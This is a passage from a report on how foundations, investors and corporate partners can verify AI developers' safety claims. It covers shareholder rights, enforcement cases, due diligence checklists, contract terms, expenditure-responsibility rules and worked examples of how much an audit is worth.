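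Liability can also make a developer understate its commitments. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, except by admitting embedded evaluators. About a month later, the company delayed training its next model by six weeks. Managers could be sued for doing less than a prospectus promises, but not for doing more. So when a developer makes a strong safety promise on its website but leaves it out of its prospectus, a funder should ask why.

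### Two rights under Delaware law

Shareholders of Delaware companies can ask to inspect certain records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating misconduct for which they already have some evidence. A general wish to check a company's safety work probably wouldn't count. Since the law changed in 2025, shareholders can mostly get only formal records, such as board minutes and the papers that directors received. These are still valuable to a safety-minded shareholder because they might show whether the board discussed a worrying test result before a release, but the company can insist that they stay confidential.

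Shareholders can also sue if directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance profit against its public purpose. In a listed company, they qualify if together they own $2 million of stock, which was about 20,600 shares at Anthropic's first closing price. A foundation could afford that, but winning would be much harder, because directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no personal conflict and make a decision that some sensible person could approve. A judge would be unlikely to overrule a board that had read a risk report and decided to release the model anyway.

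### How regulators have punished false AI claims

US authorities have acted against false claims about AI, mostly by small companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. They said workers in the Philippines were manually completing purchases that the app was supposed to make automatically.

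The case closest to a safety claim concerned Evolv, which sold AI-based weapon scanners to schools. The Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons, and alleged that one had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. In a 2024 settlement, Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts.

In all these cases, investigators could check the claim against a fact, such as who completed the purchase or whether the scanner found the knife. None involved a leading developer's claim that its risks were low, a kind of claim that no single record could disprove. A false claim to have run a particular test would be easier to punish.

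### Can shareholders vote for more disclosure?

Shareholders in listed companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. The votes are usually advisory, so managers can ignore even a majority, but strong support for a proposal embarrasses them.

Proposals about AI have done fairly well for shareholder proposals. In 2024, a proposal for more transparency about AI got about 43% of the vote at Netflix and 37% at Apple. A proposal about the data used to train AI got 36% at Microsoft that December. Proposals for reports on AI-driven misinformation got only about 17% at Meta and 18% at Alphabet, but the founders of both companies hold shares with extra votes, so support among other shareholders was considerably higher.

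These proposals mostly concerned copyright, privacy, jobs and misinformation, but the newest ones are about money. On November 30, 2026, SOC Investment Group, which presses companies on behalf of pension fund investors, announced proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. According to its *Artificial Intelligence*, the group is asking each company to disclose the revenue from its AI products and the revenue it would need to earn a competitive return on its spending. Those figures could still help a safety-minded investor see how much pressure a developer is under to release products quickly.

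SOC had less success with Anthropic's offering. In an October letter it asked three of the banks involved, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the sale, and in a November letter it urged pension funds to be cautious. The sale went ahead eight days later.

A shareholder proposal on safety at Anthropic would fail without the founders' support, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the vote. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, a shareholder must also have held $25,000 of stock for a year, or smaller amounts for longer, before filing a proposal. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in the offering could not file one until November 2027.

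## How would a funder build a verification plan?

A funder should settle most of its verification plan before it hands over its money, because that is when it has the most bargaining power. The plan should name the claims that the funding decision depends on, who will check them, and what the funder will do if one turns out to be false.

### Before funding

Many safety claims are so vague that no finding could contradict them. A funder can ask the developer to help rewrite the important ones with dates, amounts and named tests. The wording and numbers below are invented, and a real developer would want to negotiate them.

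| Original claim | Version that could fail |
| --- | --- |
| "We test before release" | "For at least 21 days before each release, staff outside the product team will run the tests in Annex A on the version we release" |
| "We invest heavily in safety" | "In 2027 the teams in Annex B will use at least 10% of our research computing hours, counted as Annex B describes" |
| "Our board can stop a release" | "The safety committee will get the test results ten days before each release, and we will tell funders every year how many releases it delayed or refused" |
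| "We will pause if a model becomes dangerous" | "If a model reaches the score in Annex C, nobody outside the testing team will use it until the named auditor confirms that its safeguards work, whatever our competitors do" |
| "The risk is low" | "We will publish our reasons and the findings that would change our minds, and a named reviewer can publish its disagreement" |

A claim that the risk is low still can't fail a check the way the other claims can, but the funder would at least hear from a critic who had seen the evidence.

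A developer may have a good reason to refuse some of this wording. For example, it may not know how much computing power it will have next year. In that case, the funder shouldn't treat a share of that computing power as something its money has bought.

Venture investors often skip this kind of work. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) describes "proxy due diligence", in which a fund assumes a start-up is trustworthy because reputable investors have already backed it. Each fund has a reason to do this. About 6% of venture investments produce most of the returns, so missing one great company can cost more than backing several bad ones, and a fund that asks too many questions may not get into the next deal. If every fund reasons this way, possibly none has checked the start-up itself. When a funder hears that a respected investor has already looked into a developer, it should ask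 which claims the investor checked and which records the investor saw.

### Do investors' checklists ask about safety?

UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a current checklist from the University of Tennessee, has eight parts and dozens of questions. It suggests starting with a 15-minute call to ask for a live demonstration, the profit margin on AI revenue, and the three biggest customers, but none of these requests is about safety.

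The full list has questions about what an AI agent can do without human approval, who has access to the model's weights, whether anyone has systematically tried to make the model produce dangerous outputs, and whether the company has a plan for incidents. It has none about whether the company has a safety framework, tests for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, or has kept its earlier safety promises, probably because many of the questions are for start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Someone who used the list to assess a developer of advanced AI could finish without asking about the dangers that donors worry about most.

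The checklist's methods would transfer well to safety claims, though. To catch companies that pass off human work as AI, investors who follow it supply inputs the staff have never seen, ask for server logs, and find out which outsider reviewed the system and what they concluded. A funder could similarly test a misuse filter by having an expert bring new attacks to a meeting and watch the developer run them.

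Other frameworks give safety more space. Radical Ventures, a fund that invests only in AI, has published one that covers social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance and technical risk. Morris and Rosenberg explain in *Underwriting Responsible AI* that investors score each threat by how likely it is and how bad it would be, and use the scores to guide discussion. This kind of scoring can hide catastrophic risks. If an investor rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1).

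Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) introduced questions about data, governance and dependence on suppliers that the institute developed with two investor networks. One of the networks, Reframe Venture, advises investors in its *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) to use the questions to decide what to investigate further, and not to send them to founders as a form. Reframe Venture also promises "no superintelligence talk" in its primer on AI, so a funder worried about losing control of AI would probably need to add its own questions.

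Few venture funds seem ready to use such tools. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of the 56 venture investors surveyed thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. UK Private Capital (2026) adds that fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence. The organisers distributed the survey through networks for responsible and impact investors, so the rest of the industry probably does less.

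World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025) counts 64 investors, with $11.3 trillion in assets, who jointly press technology companies about AI. Between 2022 and 2024, 19 of the 44 companies they targeted published new AI principles, though some might have done so anyway. Principles are also easy to produce. Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot* reports that 38% of major technology companies publish AI principles, but none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments.

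In October 2026 a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion asked companies for evidence that they implement their policies. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, welcomes this but notes that the coalition avoids the questions that divide investors. Caldecott's project, Silicon Boundaries, lists 15 such questions, including whether AI progress should slow down and whether developers should submit to independent audits. Answering them can help a funder choose which claims to check, though it doesn't verify any of those claims. An investor who mainly fears that a rival country will take the lead might ask how well a developer protects its weights from theft, while one who fears losing control of AI might ask how the developer monitors its internal models.

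### What to put in the contract

Venture investors usually get reports through an investors' rights agreement. The US venture capital association's model *Investors' Rights Agreement* (NVCA, 2025) lists information rights as one of the most common subjects of these agreements. Information rights are contract terms that entitle a funder to specified records or reports. They normally cover finances and operations, but a funder could ask for safety terms too.

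| Term | What the developer would agree to | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident notice | Report any serious safety incident within 72 hours, including incidents during internal use | Both sides have to define "serious" in advance |
| Notice of changes | Give 60 days' notice before weakening its safety framework, with a marked-up copy and reasons | It may need to act fast, so the term should exempt changes that only add protection |
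| Named auditor | Give a specified auditor access to listed records, staff and model versions, and let it publish its conclusions | Few auditors are qualified, and access creates a security risk |
| Preserved evidence | Keep test logs and the tested versions of models for two years | Stored models are a target for thieves |
| Yearly statement | Have a senior executive sign a list of commitments and whether the developer met each one | The executive may sign without checking, so each entry should cite a record |

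The law firm DWF says companies often limit information rights to their major investors, partly to protect sensitive information. Another law firm, Nixon Peabody, says these rights also tend to end when a company lists its shares. An investor could negotiate a separate agreement that continues after the listing. But a listed company generally can't give one shareholder private information that would move the share price unless the shareholder agrees to keep it confidential, and the shareholder then can't trade on it. If a developer may soon list its shares, a promise to publish safety information would be more useful to a funder than a promise to send it privately.

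Paying in stages lets a funder keep some bargaining power after it signs. A foundation making a $12 million grant might pay $3 million on signing, $4 million when the auditor confirms that it has the promised access, $3 million when the auditor publishes its report, and $2 million when the developer fixes or answers the findings. None of these payments should depend on a favourable report, because that would give the developer a reason to steer the auditor away from problems.

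Investors can also tie payments to safety milestones. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* now include terms for releasing money when a company reaches a milestone. But Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* describes an optional clause that converts an investor's preferred shares into common stock if the investor fails to make a later payment, which removes the protections those shares carried. An investor who withheld money over a missed safety milestone could trigger that clause. The contract should therefore excuse the payment if the developer misses a safety milestone, and name a third party to decide whether it did.

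### Expenditure responsibility

US law generally requires private foundations to check how recipients that aren't public charities use their money. This duty is called expenditure responsibility. Most leading AI developers are companies, so a foundation that funds one directly will usually have to comply. The duty usually doesn't apply to a grant to a university laboratory.

The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out steps for seeing that a grant is spent on its purpose. Before making a grant, the foundation looks into the recipient's history, managers and practices. An officer of the recipient then signs an agreement to repay any money not used for the grant's purpose, report every year on spending and progress, open its books at reasonable times, and not spend the money on lobbying or elections. The foundation must take reasonable steps to see that the money goes to its purpose, collect the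 reports, and tell the IRS about the grant. If it fails to do any one of these, it owes a tax that starts at 20% of the grant.

Similar rules cover program-related investments, which a foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose and only secondarily, if at all, for profit. According to the IRS's *Terms of program-related investments*, the company must provide the kind of yearly financial report a commercial investor would normally require, and a statement that it has complied with the investment's terms.

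These rules track money, so a foundation can satisfy them without verifying any safety claims. *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that a foundation "is not an insurer" of what its grantee does. The foundation doesn't have to verify the grantee's reports unless it has reason to doubt them, and it can rely on a statement from one of the grantee's officers. One of the regulation's examples allows something close to proxy due diligence. The foundation in that example needs no further inquiry because the applicant has a good reputation and another foundation was satisfied with how it had used a grant.

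Suppose a foundation gives a developer $5 million for safety tests. The developer's reports might prove that it spent $5 million on testers' salaries, but not that the tests were any good or that it hadn't cut its own testing budget by the same amount.

A foundation can make the rules more useful by defining the grant's purpose narrowly. The regulation lets a grantee depart from its budget as long as the spending fits the purpose in the agreement. If that purpose is "to advance AI safety", almost any spending will fit. If the purpose is to test before release, by a named method, whether each new model helps users with biological weapons, the foundation has a much better chance of getting its money back when the developer spends it on something else.

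### During the relationship

Someone at the funder has to read what the developer sends. In a venture fund, that person shouldn't be the partner whose pay depends on the deal. They should compare each new version of the safety framework with the previous one, notice when a promised report doesn't arrive, and ask for the records behind a few claims chosen at random.

Even a small random check can be useful. Suppose a developer sends 12 test reports a year, and the funder picks three at random and asks for the full logs. If four of the 12 reports aren't based on a proper test, the funder has about a 75% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one report is bad, the chance falls to 25%. The developer mustn't know in advance which reports the funder will choose.

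Some events should prompt a closer look, such as a much more capable model, a serious incident or the departure of the head of safety. If the developer changes its auditor, the funder should phone the old one and ask why.

### On breach

The funder's response to a broken commitment should depend on what went wrong. If a report is late, the funder might give the developer 30 days to deliver it. If the developer promised 21 days of testing and did nine, the funder could withhold the next payment until the auditor confirms that the developer has completed the tests and changed its release procedure. If an executive knowingly signed a false statement, the funder could end the relationship and demand the return of any unspent money.

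Foundations with expenditure responsibility have less choice. When a grantee misuses money for the first time, the IRS's *Violations of expenditure responsibility requirements* says a foundation can avoid the tax by taking all reasonable steps to recover the money or have the grantee restore it. The foundation must also withhold further payments until the grantee promises not to misuse money again and takes "extraordinary precautions". Under the regulation, reasonable steps include a lawsuit where appropriate, but not if winning would probably yield no money.

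Investors usually can't ask for their money back, but they could negotiate a right to sell their shares back to the developer if a signed safety statement proves false. That right would be worth little if the developer had run out of cash. A rich developer could easily return $10 million and might worry more about publicity, so a funder shouldn't sign anything that prevents it from announcing that it has stopped funding the developer and why. The funder should also complain promptly and in writing, to avoid suing too late, as Musk did.

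### How much is a passed audit worth?

A funder can estimate how much an audit should change its mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder thinks a safety claim has a 60% chance of being true, and that an auditor would pass 95% of true claims. How much the audit should change the funder's mind then depends on how many false claims the auditor would also pass. To compare a lenient auditor with a strict one, we can imagine each reviewing the same 1,000 such claims, of which 600 are true.

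| | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True claims that pass | 570 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
| False claims that pass | 280 of 400 (70%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Chance that a claim is true if it passes | 570/850 = 67% | 570/650 = 88% |
| Chance that a claim is true if it fails | 30/150 = 20% | 30/350 = 9% |

A pass from the lenient auditor raises the chance only from 60% to 67%. A failure is much more informative, because this auditor rarely fails anyone.

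The funder can use the same numbers to work out the most it should pay for an audit. Suppose a $10 million grant does $20 million worth of good if the claim is true and none if it is false. Without an audit, the expected gain is $2 million (60% of $20 million, minus $10 million). If the funder makes the grant only after a pass from the strict auditor, it makes the grant in 65% of all cases, and in 57% of all cases it makes the grant and the claim is true. The expected gain is then $4.9 million (57% of $20 million, minus 65% of $10 million), so the strict audit is worth up to $2.9 million. By the same calculation, the lenient audit is worth up to $0.9 million.

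Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many false claims an AI auditor would pass, so funders can only make a rough guess from how much the auditor had to take on trust and who chose and paid it. In the Gujarat experiment, new rules on who chose and paid auditors, along with repeat checks, greatly reduced false reports. Funders could get a better estimate by hiding known faults in the test records an auditor reviews and counting how many it misses.

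### What different funders can do

A small donor can't pay for an audit on its own. The strict audit in the example above was worth 29% of the grant. For a $50,000 grant, that is $14,500, probably far less than the audit would cost. The donor also can't realistically negotiate terms with a large developer. It could still spend a day or two checking the claim that matters most to it, by reading the published evidence and contacting the outside testers. It could also give its money to an independent evaluator instead of the developer.

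A seed investor, who backs a company at its start, might put in only $2 million but has much more influence. The company needs the money and may have no policies yet, so the investor can ask for a safety framework and an outside auditor before anyone has a reason to resist them. The main danger is that these terms won't last, because later investors with more money can ask to renegotiate them. Powers written into the company's charter are harder to remove than a promise in one investor's contract, though a large enough majority of shareholders can usually change the charter.

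A large corporate partner can ask for almost anything because it often supplies computing power or customers as well as money. Microsoft, for example, got OpenAI to agree that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence. A partner could also refuse to offer a new model to its own customers until an auditor has reported on it, and it can compare the developer's claims with what it sees when it runs the models for those customers. But the partner earns money from releases, so other funders shouldn't assume it will use this power.

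Funders can share the cost of an audit. If the strict audit in the example cost $3 million, a funder who valued it at $2.9 million wouldn't buy it alone, but five such funders could pay $600,000 each. They would put the money in a common fund and let someone with no stake in the developer choose the auditor. The developer would also benefit, since it would answer one set of questions instead of five.

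There is a precedent for the funding, though not yet for the audits. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* introduces a non-profit that researches how to audit advanced AI and plans some pilot audits. Its funders include current and former employees of AI developers, an insurance-related company and Coefficient Giving. No funder provides a majority of its money, which makes it harder for any one of them to control the institute, though several AI developers have also offered it free use of their models.

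A funder could avoid paying for a pooled audit by waiting for the published report. If every funder did this, the audit would not happen. To encourage contributions, the organisers could collect pledges that fall due only when the total covers the cost, and let contributors question the auditor directly.

### What if the developer refuses?

Developers with plenty of money can turn down a demanding funder, and many venture funds won't make demands for fear of losing the deal. The funds' own backers could help by asking the funds what they check. Reframe Venture argues that pension funds and other institutions that invest in venture funds have more power than they think, especially when those funds struggle to raise money. But Pandian and Dunbar, who work on private equity for the Principles for Responsible Investment, suspect that most of the questions these institutions ask venture funds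 about environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues are light.

Aran and Packin note that investors usually check more carefully in a downturn, when deals slow down. Funders who agree on standard safety terms during a boom would have them ready when developers next need money.

A funder can also learn a little from a refusal. A busy developer might refuse every request from a small donor, even if its safety work is good. A refusal would be more worrying if a large group of funders had asked for something that the developer's competitors already provide.

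### Can an audit do harm?

A passed audit may make a funder too confident. Suppose the funder in the example had initially thought the claim was 40% likely to be true. A pass from the lenient auditor would raise that to 48%, still below the 50% at which the grant breaks even. A funder that saw only the word "passed" would probably make the grant anyway, and would be worse off than if it had never commissioned the audit.

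Growing demand for audits could make low-quality ones more common. Brundage wants investors to ask for audits but warns against auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. Before the audit, a funder can write down how much a pass or a failure would change its estimate of whether the safety claim is true, then have someone outside the deal compare that note with the final decision.

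### Should anyone fund these developers at all?

Some critics think that no available check could justify funding a company that is racing to build more powerful AI. They argue that the money speeds up the race even if every safety claim is true, that it lends the developer the funder's reputation, and that the developer can drop its promises once the funder has paid. Funders who accept this argument would do better to support outside evaluators or work on regulation.

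Others think that backing the more careful developer is worthwhile even if funders can verify very little. They argue that companies will build advanced AI anyway, and that a careful company among the leaders can show that safeguards are affordable, which makes it easier for competitors to copy them and for governments to require them. This approach also needs less verification, because the funder only has to know which developer is more careful. Published scorecards broadly agree on which developers come first and last, though they share many of their sources. If safety-minded funders all refused to back developers, only funders who ask fewer questions would be left. Critics can reply that these less demanding funders already provide most of the money.

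Funding a developer makes sense if p × B is greater than H, where p is the chance that the developer is as careful as it claims, B is the good the funding does if so, and H is the harm the funding does by speeding up AI, whether or not the claim is true. If B is 5 and H is 4, measured in the same unit, p has to be above 80%. The 88% chance after a pass from the strict auditor would be enough, but the 67% chance after a pass from the lenient one wouldn't.

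Funders who would refuse to back any leading developer believe that H is bigger than B, so even proof that the developer was careful wouldn't change their minds. Others would back the more careful developer because they think H is close to zero, since someone else would provide the money if they didn't, so a modest p is enough for them to fund it.

The size of the contribution also matters. A $10 million grant to Anthropic would be about one part in 8,000 of what its stock offering raised, so adding it to the company's general budget would probably do very little harm or good. The grant could do much more if it paid for a specific safety project that the company wouldn't otherwise fund, or for an audit that other funders could use.
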